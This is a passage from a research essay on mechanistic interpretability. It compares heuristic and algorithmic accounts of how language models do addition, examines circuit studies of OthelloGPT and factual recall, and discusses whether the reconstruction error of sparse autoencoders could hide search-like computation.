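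This is good evidence that OthelloGPT contains many local rules and weaker evidence that it contains nothing else. An average effect of 1.5% does not rule out other mechanisms. The students tested their circuit for recognising empty squares on 50 games but did not check that the network relies on it exclusively, and they called their work an interim report. They also pointed out that the network may be too large for its task. A model of the same size can learn chess, so OthelloGPT has the capacity to memorise many rules, and a smaller network might have to learn something more compact.

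The network's architecture also limits which methods it can use. OthelloGPT cannot follow a whole game as a person does, by updating one board after each move. Each layer can use only what earlier layers computed about previous moves, so eight layers are too few for dozens of updates in sequence. A collection of overlapping rules may be close to the best method available to it.

OthelloGPT only has to list legal moves, and search would not help with that. We would therefore expect it to contain rules and no search, whether training produces search wherever search would help or never produces it at all. Finding rules in OthelloGPT does not favor either hypothesis. The finding does bear on whether a network learns one compact procedure when many local rules would also work, which is closer to how Mitchell uses it.

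### Inputs on which rules and search disagree

Any study of this kind can distinguish heuristics from search only if the two would produce different outputs on the inputs it uses. This is true even when the study looks inside the network, because causal experiments measure effects on the output.

Suppose that, in the chess position with the black king behind three unmoved pawns, a network has both a crude pattern for the rook move and a search that checks Black's replies. When the move really is checkmate, the pattern and the search lead to the same move. Switching off the search therefore doesn't change the network's move, and a circuit that contains only the pattern looks complete. But when a black knight on f6 can capture the rook, using the pattern alone loses a piece.

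Such inputs also have to be common enough to affect the average. If 5% of the test positions contain the knight, the circuit without the search still matches the full network on the other 95%. Published circuits often do worse. The one Wang and colleagues found recovers 87% of the model's average margin between the two names. An average over all test positions would hide that the failures come from the only positions that require search.

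If Hanna and Ameisen had used only nouns that take "a" in their test of "a" and "an", they would have found almost no sign of planning in a model that plans, because the default and the plan agree on those nouns.

A single disagreement is not enough, because a network can learn an exception about knights as one more rule. The inputs must be new and varied enough that rules learned in training are unlikely to cover them. None of the four benchmark tasks, as Mueller and colleagues analyse them, meets this requirement. The indirect-object and colour prompts contain their own answers, two-digit sums need no comparison of alternatives, and in the science questions a lookup table replaces the step where search could occur.

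### Factual recall as a less convenient target

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain how a language model looks up facts, a problem they chose because they expected it to be hard. Most circuit studies depend on a task that involves only a few components, but a model that stores more facts than it has neurons probably spreads each fact over many neurons.

Even so, they first had to find a narrow task. They asked Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays, using prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The only answers were baseball, basketball and American football, each a single token.

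The broad structure of the circuit was clear. Two early attention layers combine the first name and surname. Five MLP layers then turn the pair into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the athlete's sport, and later attention heads carry the sport to the output. When the team removed the rest of the network, those five layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

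The team could not explain how the five layers do this. One hypothesis was that single neurons recognise a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" in one step and directly signal the sport. But the neurons closest to the output depended on earlier neurons that had already begun to combine the names. Another hypothesis was that the first few layers give each athlete an arbitrary code, which the remaining layers look up. In that case the classifier should have identified the sport no better than chance from the coding layers, but its accuracy improved steadily through them. The team gave up on a full explanation after six to seven person-months.

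They thought there may be little to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball does not help work out that George Brett played baseball, so the network has to store each case separately. A table of unrelated facts doesn't need the intermediate steps that researchers can look for in a general procedure. To test this, the team trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew all the data.

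Later work has explained more of the process but hasn't solved this part. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the correct answer. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) instead built MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts, but noted that the mechanisms language models use are still unclear.

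The failure on factual recall complicates the objection that studying convenient tasks makes networks look shallow. Factual recall is an inconvenient task, but it appears to involve memorisation, which is shallower than the name-copying rule in GPT-2 small. Researchers who prefer tasks with short, describable solutions will therefore miss large lookup tables as well as search. If much of what they have not explained consists of stored facts, the published circuits could make networks look more systematic than they are. The literature could still under-represent search as well.

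### The case for and against hand-picked tasks

Critics of toy and hand-picked tasks argue that these tasks have held the field back, because methods that succeed on them may fail elsewhere. The factual-recall team warned that lessons from a toy model are useful only to the extent that it resembles the real model. They also thought that failure on one task should make researchers more pessimistic about the next. Sharkey and colleagues go further and doubt that researchers can reverse-engineer a network effectively by choosing a task first and then studying how the model performs it.

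Wang and colleagues defend narrow tasks by comparing them to model organisms in biology, the few species that laboratories study closely to learn about many others. When they switched off the heads in their circuit that copy the name, other heads took over the copying. This gave later researchers a more general warning that switching off a part may not reveal what it normally does.

Nobody knows the right explanation for an arbitrary behaviour of a large model, so a wrong one can pass unnoticed. Mueller and colleagues therefore included a model that they had trained to do the indirect-object task with a circuit of known design. They scored each method by how well it ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and random rankings scored 0.44. The best method reached 0.81. Without a known circuit, patching the connections one at a time might have seemed the most trustworthy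 method, because it measures each effect exactly instead of estimating it, but it scored only 0.28. They suggest this may be partly because it runs slowly, which forced them to use fewer examples.

This justifies developing methods on simple tasks, but not treating those tasks as a representative sample of what networks do. Biologists learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies, but they couldn't use the species kept in laboratories to estimate what share of animals have wings. The known circuit in the benchmark also implements the rule about repeated names, so a method that recovers it has been shown to find a mechanism without search. To learn whether the same method would detect search, researchers would have to test it on a network they know is searching.

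## One task with two verdicts: addition as heuristics and as an algorithm

Besides a model and a task, researchers have to choose a unit of analysis, such as single neurons or a pattern that thousands of neurons form together. This choice can decide whether a network appears to use heuristics or an algorithm. Addition is a clear case, because two teams studied it in two of the same models and came to opposite conclusions. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe single neurons and conclude that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe how models represent numbers and conclude that they add with an algorithm.

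### Addition neuron by neuron

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", consisted of two numbers from 0 to 300, an operator and an equals sign. For each of the four basic operators, they sampled 100 prompts that the model completed correctly and used another 100 to evaluate the result.

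"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" locates the circuit by patching one attention head or MLP layer at a time, pairing each prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", with one that has a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. Replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation gave a mean faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operators, although this mean can hide failures on particular prompts.

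A linear classifier could read the answer at the final position only from layer 16 onwards, so the team examined the MLP neurons in the last 16 layers. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) was enough for high faithfulness, which gave them 3,200 neurons for each operator.

They then plotted how active each neuron was for every pair of numbers, and many plots showed patterns that a person can name. One neuron, for example, is strongly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. They used these plots to draw up a list of rule types. A neuron might respond when an operand or the result falls within some range, leaves a certain remainder (such as 2 when divided by 5), or has particular digits, or when the two operands are equal. For division, they added a type for neurons that respond mainly to a small set of unrelated results.

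A program matched neurons to these rules. Suppose 9,000 of the possible sums end in 2. The program takes the 9,000 sums whose correct answers a neuron supports most strongly and counts how many end in 2. If at least 60% do, the program labels the neuron as implementing the rule "result ends in 2". By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule. The correct matches aren't known, so the team chose the 60% threshold after estimating the number of false matches by hand.

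Two knockout experiments tested whether the rules matter. In one, the team switched off all neurons that matched a given rule. Accuracy fell more on prompts that satisfy the rule than on prompts that don't, with an average drop of 29 points from 95%. They say it did not fall further because some neurons stay inactive on prompts that satisfy their rule and because several rules support each answer.

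In the other experiment, they used the numbers in a prompt to work out which rules the prompt satisfies, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules the prompt does not satisfy. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at early stages of training. They could therefore predict from the numbers alone which neurons an answer depends on.

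Nikankin and colleagues warn that human bias limits their classification, because they defined the rule types by what people can recognise. The 9% of neurons that matched no rule showed no clear pattern, but the researchers think some may follow rules that people have not understood. They also restrict their conclusion to models that store several digits in one token. People add digit by digit, and a model that receives single digits might do something similar.

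### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how a model represents a number before it does any addition. They ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and examined the activations after the first layer. Parts of the activations repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and for numbers below 100, another part grew steadily with the number. They also included a period of 100, partly because its signal was strong and partly because people count in tens, so their account contains a human assumption about which patterns to look for.

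They model the activation for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)],

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. A circle combined with a straight line gives a helix, the shape of a corkscrew, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for their combination of one line and four circles.

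To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted the fitted helix for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21 units, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. With the same number of dimensions, principal component analysis, a baseline that keeps the directions in which activations vary most and assumes nothing about their shape, raised the score by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

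They propose that GPT-J then adds with a procedure called the Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described in a tiny network:

1. GPT-J represents each of the two numbers as a helix at that number's position in the text.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

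There is strong evidence that a helix for the sum exists. At some layers, a nine-parameter fit reproduced the effect of the activations at the final position better than 27 principal components did. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

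The evidence for step 3, where the addition happens, is weaker. They suspect that the network uses the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not isolate this computation. They know the inputs and outputs of this step, but not how the layers get from one to the other.

The helix also leaves out some of what GPT-J represents about numbers. It beat the plain baseline on addition, on subtracting 23 and on telling odd from even numbers, but did worse on dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder (4.55 against 5.24), on multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and on solving x − a = 0 (4.56 against 4.77).

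### What the two studies have in common

The overlap between the studies is smaller than their titles suggest.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Shared models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B |
| Other models | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B | Llama3.1-8B |
| Model studied in most detail | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Prompt for GPT-J | The bare sum | "Output ONLY a number." before the sum |
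| GPT-J's accuracy on addition | 23% | 80.5% |
| Main unit | Single neurons | The representation of a number |

The two papers used different prompts for both of the models they share. Kantamneni and Tegmark first tried bare sums but got much better results with an instruction. Both teams ran their patching experiments only on sums the model answered correctly, so the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found for GPT-J describes the minority of sums it gets right without an instruction. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from differences in models and prompts. Applying both descriptions to a single sum shows how much could come from the unit of analysis alone.

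### 27 + 45 under both descriptions

Suppose a bag of heuristics contains three rules, each of a type that Nikankin and colleagues report. The first is active when the result is between 60 and 90, the second when it ends in 2, and the third when it is a multiple of 8. All three are active for 27 + 45, and each adds one point to every answer that fits it. The correct answer, 72, is the only one that gets three points. The answers 62 and 82 get two because they aren't multiples of 8, and 64 gets two because it doesn't end in 2.

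In the Clock description, 27 and 45 each have an angle on every circle, and the network adds the angles. Leaving out full turns gives:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 45 | Angle of the sum | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves remainder 2 on division by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 162° | 259.2° | Its last two digits are 72 |

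With the circle of period 100 alone, a little noise would turn 72 into 71 or 73, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. The circles with shorter periods keep neighbours well apart. If all four circles count equally, a candidate's score is the sum of the cosines of its angular distances from the answer. The score is 4 for 72, about 1.1 for 71, and 3.8 for 62 and 82. The number 172 also scores 4, so the network needs the straight line to distinguish it from 72.

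In both descriptions, many partial contributions add up, and the wrong answers with the most support include numbers that are off by ten. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the conversion of the helix into an answer rather than to a failure to carry the ten, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry.

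A single neuron can also fit both descriptions. For example, a neuron's activity might follow cos(2π(s − 2)/10), where s is the sum, with negative values set to zero. The neuron would be fully active when s ends in 2, 81% as active when s ends in 1 or 3, 31% as active when s ends in 0 or 4, and otherwise inactive. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a readout of the circle with period 10.

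If the neuron also raises the scores of answers along the same wave, the sums it supports most would all end in 2. The matching program would then give the neuron a perfect score for the rule "result ends in 2", because the program checks only which sums rank highest, not the 81% response to their neighbours.

One of the addition neurons that Nikankin and colleagues list for Llama3-8B looks much like this. The number tokens it favours most include 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963. They classify it under digit patterns such as "the tens digit is 6", but a readout of a circle with period 100 would also produce a pattern that repeats every hundred. Another neuron favours 250 to 259 without such repetition, which a circle with period 100 can explain only if the straight line also contributes.

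The name "result ends in 2" also leaves out part of the computation. The result isn't in the prompt, so the network must respond to ten pairs of last digits, including 7 and 5, 1 and 1, and 3 and 9. It could have memorised the pairs or added two angles. A plot of the neuron's activity would look the same either way, so it cannot show whether the network added before the rule applied.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

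In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connect the two descriptions in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" To answer that question, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, which suggested that the model might move six steps around the circle instead.

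The team showed this by moving activations between tasks. When they inserted activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model never answered with a month. It produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. Such answers would be expected if the inserted activations fixed the last two digits but not the hundreds. In the other direction, activations from 6 + 8 made the model answer "February" to other questions about months.

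The sum first appears in layer 18, where 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the computation. Switching them off lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the activation in a fixed direction on the circle for its period, by an amount that depends on the two numbers. Together, the pushes in a group point to the sum's position on that circle.

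Some of these neurons look like simple heuristics when examined individually. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and another only when two even numbers are added. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. A study that listed neurons and their rules would find parity rules, while a study of the geometry would find a circle with period 2. Both would be correct, because the parity neurons write to that circle.

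The model uses the same neurons for written sums as for questions about hours, weekdays and months, so this mechanism is more general than the word "heuristic" suggests. The model is less reliable at converting the sum back to a month. It was always right when the sum was at most 12 but only 55% accurate when the sum was higher. Even when it gave the wrong month, inserting its activations into an ordinary sum recovered the correct total 63% of the time.

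Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it converts the total into a month. They could steer answers by changing a number's position on the circles, but they had to amplify the signal tenfold, and the steering largely failed on some prompts. The small neuron set did worse on sums of two large numbers, probably because it lacks some neurons with long periods.

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) seems to support the view that Llama-3-8B-Instruct adds by a procedure closer to the one taught in school. Yan trained linear classifiers on the model's internal activations to detect whether a sum requires a carry. These classifiers were almost always right by layer 19, around the layer where another classifier could read the sum itself. Yan takes the orderly sequence in which such information appears as evidence that the model computes sums rather than recalling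 them, but not as proof that it follows a human algorithm. The experiments don't test whether the model uses the carry information.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have had a similar dispute about much smaller networks trained only to do modular addition, which starts again at zero after a fixed number, as when eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. Two circuits, known as the clock and the pizza, both place the two inputs on a circle. The clock circuit adds their angles, while the pizza circuit averages the two points. Researchers described these circuits as two algorithms because their neurons behave differently.

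McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both carry out the same algorithm when described more abstractly. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. In the networks, each neuron's activity follows a wave, and the neuron is active for a group of answers that includes the correct one. Combining several waves with different frequencies gives one answer the highest score.

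They tested this on networks with one to four layers and many settings. In plain networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy on the test set. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, needed a more complicated wave in the later layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

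Nikankin and colleagues would classify a condition such as "the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" as a heuristic, but the right set of such conditions determines the exact answer for every input. A mechanism can therefore consist of many independent rules and still be an algorithm.

The unified description leaves out how the network combines the two inputs, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues can be right about the abstract algorithm while the earlier researchers are right about the difference between the circuits. Their result shows how a verdict can change with the level of description, but not how a language model adds, because their networks did only modular addition.

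### Choosing between the explanations

Either Nikankin and colleagues or Kantamneni and Tegmark may be wrong. Their wording conflicts, since Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use robust algorithms, but their main experiments do not settle the question. Removing neurons that respond to sums ending in 2 should hurt those sums most even if the models use the Clock algorithm, so the knockout results fit both accounts.

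Nikankin and colleagues also contrast the models' errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a correct procedure can still make mistakes when it works with noisy quantities. Answers that are off by ten are consistent with both heuristics and an algorithm. On the algorithm side, a helix for the sum is compatible with any method of producing the sum, including memorising many digit pairs. Each team has good evidence for what it measured but weaker evidence for its claim about how the models add overall.

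The two accounts may also describe the same mechanism at different levels. Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because the neurons they studied respond to simple patterns and together build the circles. Nikankin and colleagues also allow for it. They call the periodic account of addition a partial view and write that some heuristics rely on periodic features.

The two mechanisms could also exist side by side. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock may be one method among several, because their fit for the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J and Pythia. They also note that some neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study of Llama3-8B seem different from those they found in GPT-J. One candidate is a subtraction neuron that favours 96, 192, 288 and 384. These are all multiples of 8, and 8 is not one of the helix's four periods. The helix also fits multiplication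 and division poorly in GPT-J.

A single mechanism, described both as heuristics and as an algorithm, explains most of the evidence on addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Other rules probably operate alongside it and may matter more for other operators. Running both analyses on the same model with the same prompts would show how many of the neurons that match a rule also belong to the circles, but nobody has done this.

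### Neither verdict is a finding of search

If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right, language models rely less on ad hoc tricks than the heuristic verdict implies, but they still do not search when they add. The Clock computes one sum without generating several plans. In both accounts, the model scores several answers and outputs the one with the highest score. If that counted as search, so would writing any word, because a language model scores its whole vocabulary each time. Comparing plans would not help with addition, just as it would not help with identifying legal moves in Othello, so the absence of search is unsurprising.

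The dispute still affects how to read studies of tasks where search would help. Suppose a chess network searches ahead, finds that a knight could capture its rook on e8, and decides not to move the rook there. One of its neurons might be active whenever a knight attacks e8, and another whenever White is about to lose a rook. A program that matched neurons to human-defined rules could label nearly all of them as heuristics, even though together they carry out a search. A match rate of 91% would therefore not be evidence against search. To detect the search, researchers would have to trace how the neurons work together over several layers and test whether changing the predicted reply changes the network's move.

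## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

Many studies of larger language models use the features of a sparse dictionary as their units instead of single neurons. The dictionary's weighted sum of features, x̂, reproduces only part of each activation x, and the reconstruction error e is the rest:

x = x̂ + e.

Researchers name and study the features in the reconstruction x̂ but have no description of the reconstruction error e, although the network's later layers use both. A network could therefore run a search whose variables lie in e, even if an analysis of its features finds only heuristics.

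### Three measures of the error

The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained. It divides the average squared length of the error by the variance of the activations:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x).

A dictionary that always returned the average activation would leave 100% of the variance unexplained, and a perfect one would leave none. Some papers instead report explained variance, the share that the dictionary captures. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations built from known features, uses it as one of its scores.

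A second measure is the loss that the error adds. Researchers replace x with x̂ while the network runs and record how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as the percentage of loss recovered, which is the share of the loss increase from removing the activation that the reconstruction avoids. That percentage depends on how they remove the activation. Suppose a model's loss is 2.00, rises to 2.18 with the reconstruction, and rises to 12.00 when the activation is set to zero. The reconstruction then recovers 98.2% of the loss. If the researchers used the average activation instead of zero and the loss rose only to 5.00, the same reconstruction would recover 94%.

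The third measure converts the added loss into training compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 kept 98.2% of its performance, measured relative to zeroing the layer. But it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

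The two figures differ for the same dictionary because zeroing a layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison, while loss falls so slowly with compute that a small increase in loss is equivalent to a large cut in training compute. Gao and colleagues consider the compute figure more natural for this reason. That figure is converted from an average loss over all kinds of text and doesn't identify which computations the error disturbed, so it doesn't mean that the dictionary misses 90% of what GPT-4 computes.

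Published values for unexplained variance are also substantial. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fits a curve relating unexplained variance to the number of features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and the Gemma values below come from that curve.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16 million | Loss recovered, compared with zeroing the layer | 98.2% |
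| GPT-4 | 16 million | Training compute of an equally good model | 10% of GPT-4's |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million | Variance unexplained | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | Variance unexplained | About 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | About 1 million | Variance unexplained | About 22% |

If the Gemma curve holds for larger dictionaries, it levels off at 18.6%. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists residuals of 0.20 to 0.28 for two Gemma 3 models and describes such residuals as small. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four dictionary types explained 71% of the variance in artificial activations but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features that generated them. So a low error doesn't guarantee that the features in x̂ are the network's own.

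In a review of this field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tabulate several quantities that papers call the "dark matter" of a dictionary. Some are shares of variance, one is the share of influence that passes through error nodes in an attribution graph, and one is the share of prompts that researchers felt they could explain. They warn that these quantities have different denominators and cannot be converted into one another. A statement such as "the dictionary explains 70% of the model" therefore has no definite meaning unless its author names the measure.

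### How predictable the error is

Engels and colleagues asked whether the error has any structure. They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error e on 150,000 of these activations and tested it on the rest.

The dictionary computes x̂ from the activation x, so the error e is always a function of x. The question was whether a linear map could capture that function. Suppose the dictionary has no feature for legal citations, but the network represents them along some direction. When the input contains a citation, both x and e contain a multiple of that direction, so a linear map can predict that part of e from x. We would therefore expect high predictability if the error consisted largely of features that the dictionary had not learned.

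Across dictionaries, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, which Engels and colleagues summarise as about half. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Shi and colleagues caution that the 15% to 72% range averages the scores of the vector's separate coordinates, including those that vary little, so it is not the predictable share of the total error.

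Dictionaries can make activations too short, but that is not the whole explanation. The reconstructions for Gemma were about 10% shorter than the originals, but a map that only corrected for this would predict an error pointing the same way as x, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

They also compared dictionaries of different sizes token by token. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error by a constant gave a good prediction of a larger one's, so the larger dictionaries mostly struggled with the same contexts. To explain this, they propose that the error has three parts:

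error = unlearned features + dense part + fitting error.

A sparse dictionary's error comes from unlearned features, a dense part, and fitting error. The dense part is whatever the network does not represent as a sum of a few active directions, which might be noise or a structure present on nearly every token. Fitting error occurs when the dictionary gets a direction or a strength slightly wrong. Widening the dictionary reduces the error from unlearned features but leaves the other two parts about as large as before. If those two parts make up most of the error at 16,384 features, a token that a small dictionary reconstructs poorly will also be reconstructed poorly by a large one.

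Subtracting the linear prediction from the error leaves what Engels and colleagues call the nonlinear error. "Nonlinear" means only that a linear map could not predict this part, not that it contains the network's most sophisticated reasoning. In middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features per token stayed the same. In some other layers it fell somewhat.

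Engels and colleagues think it consists mostly of fitting error. To check, they took reconstructed activations, whose features they knew, and added noise to the activation to stand for the dense part and to the reconstruction to stand for fitting error. Their estimates of the two parts correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts they had added. The method worked less well on activations built from random directions, so it depends on the artificial data resembling real activations.

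New dictionaries trained on each part of the error also gave somewhat different results. The one for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. Features from the nonlinear part scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are consistent with the explanation but small. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so neither part was much more important than the other relative to its size.

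Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error, with limited success. They first kept the dictionary's directions fixed and used a slower algorithm, gradient pursuit, to choose better strengths for each activation. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error. They then tried to predict the error from dictionaries trained on earlier parts of the network, which predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. Some of the error at one layer therefore comes from things that earlier dictionaries can describe, but most of it does not.

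### Why rare features get no direction

A dictionary has a limited number of directions, and training fills them with frequent features first. If a feature is active on a share ρ of tokens, always with strength a, giving it its own direction reduces the average squared error by about ρa². At equal strength, giving a direction to a feature that appears on one token in 1,000 therefore reduces the error 100 times as much as giving one to a feature that appears on one token in 100,000.

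Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature, averaging over inputs multiplies the correction to its direction by ρ, so the same error produces a smaller update when the feature is rarer.

Engels and colleagues cite work by Adly Templeton's team at Anthropic, which found that dictionaries are more likely to learn a feature for a particular chemical element, city, animal or food the more often it occurs in the data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a dictionary for an image model had no dedicated feature for birds with purple underparts, because very few of the photographs showed one. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes recovering rare concepts by training specialised dictionaries on a narrow subject.

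Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features per token. A dictionary of a given size therefore leaves more unexplained in larger models, which are the ones we would most expect to plan.

Suppose a language model compares lines of play only when it reads a chess position, which happens on one token in a million. The 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used to train a sparse dictionary on GPT-4 would include 40,000 such tokens. That is enough for a person to notice a pattern, but the dictionary could easily have no direction for a candidate move, because its directions are limited and other features are a thousand times as common.

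Sparse dictionaries capture frequent variables better than rare ones, so a literature that relies on them describes common computations better than rare ones. If a search variable is too rare to get a direction in the dictionary, a heuristic used in the same chess positions would be just as rare and would get no direction either. The bias therefore makes networks look shallow only if the variables used in search are rarer than those used in heuristics. They might be, if networks use search only for unusual problems. They might also be more common, because a search procedure can use the same variables (such as the score of the best move so far) for many different positions, whereas a bag of heuristics needs a separate rule for each pattern.

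### A small variable that decides the output

Variance measures how much an activation changes, not how much the changes matter. In the chess position where White can move a rook to e8, suppose a black knight on f6 guards that square in half of the examples. The network computes whether the knight can capture the rook and stores the result in a variable v, which is +1 if the move is safe and −1 if not. A later layer uses v, and the network moves the rook only when v is +1.

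Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100 over these positions. The network writes 0.71v along a unit vector u, so v contributes a variance of 0.71² ≈ 0.5, or 0.5% of the total. Suppose also that a dictionary reproduces 80% of the variance but has no feature for v. Its reconstruction then contains only the average of v, which is zero, whether or not the knight is there.

With the reconstruction in place, the later layer can no longer distinguish the two cases. Yet adding v to the dictionary would reduce the unexplained variance only from 20% to 19.5%. The error could contain 40 independent variables of this size, and even if the dictionary left only 1% of the variance unexplained, the error could still contain two.

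Researchers would also miss the omission if they measured the added loss on ordinary text. Guessing between two equally likely moves adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss for each decision. If such a decision occurs once in 1,000 tokens, the average loss rises by about 0.0007. A test restricted to these chess positions would show the full 0.69, so the useful measurement is the added loss on inputs where search would matter.

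Researchers have measured similar gaps between variance and effect in real models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment from Anthropic's July 2026 work on directions tied to particular words. The 16 best directions of this kind captured only 6 to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation. When the researchers swapped that component for another concept's, the second concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation. The component was not part of a dictionary's error, so the result does not establish that dictionaries miss it.

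A large reconstruction error may also have little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues also report that Dan Braun and colleagues found a dictionary that used 593 features to represent the direction of highest variance at one point in a network. Beyond the first token, changing that direction did not affect the output. A dictionary trained to preserve the network's output used only two features for it. Much of a 20% error might therefore have no effect on what the network does.

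### Wrong features inside the reconstruction

Training can blend a missing variable into a feature that seems to mean something simpler, so the variable may not be in the error. One cause is the sparsity level, the number of features a dictionary may use per token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. A dictionary allowed to use 11 features per token recovered all 50. When the limit was 5, the dictionary mixed features that tended to occur together, and every feature in it was affected.

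Training rewards this mixing because a blended direction reproduces parts of several features at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also constructed a dictionary with the 50 correct directions and let it use only 5 at a time. Its average squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the dictionary with mixed directions, so a researcher who chose the dictionary with the lower error would discard the correct one. Allowing too many active features also produced mixtures, but many of the features were still correct.

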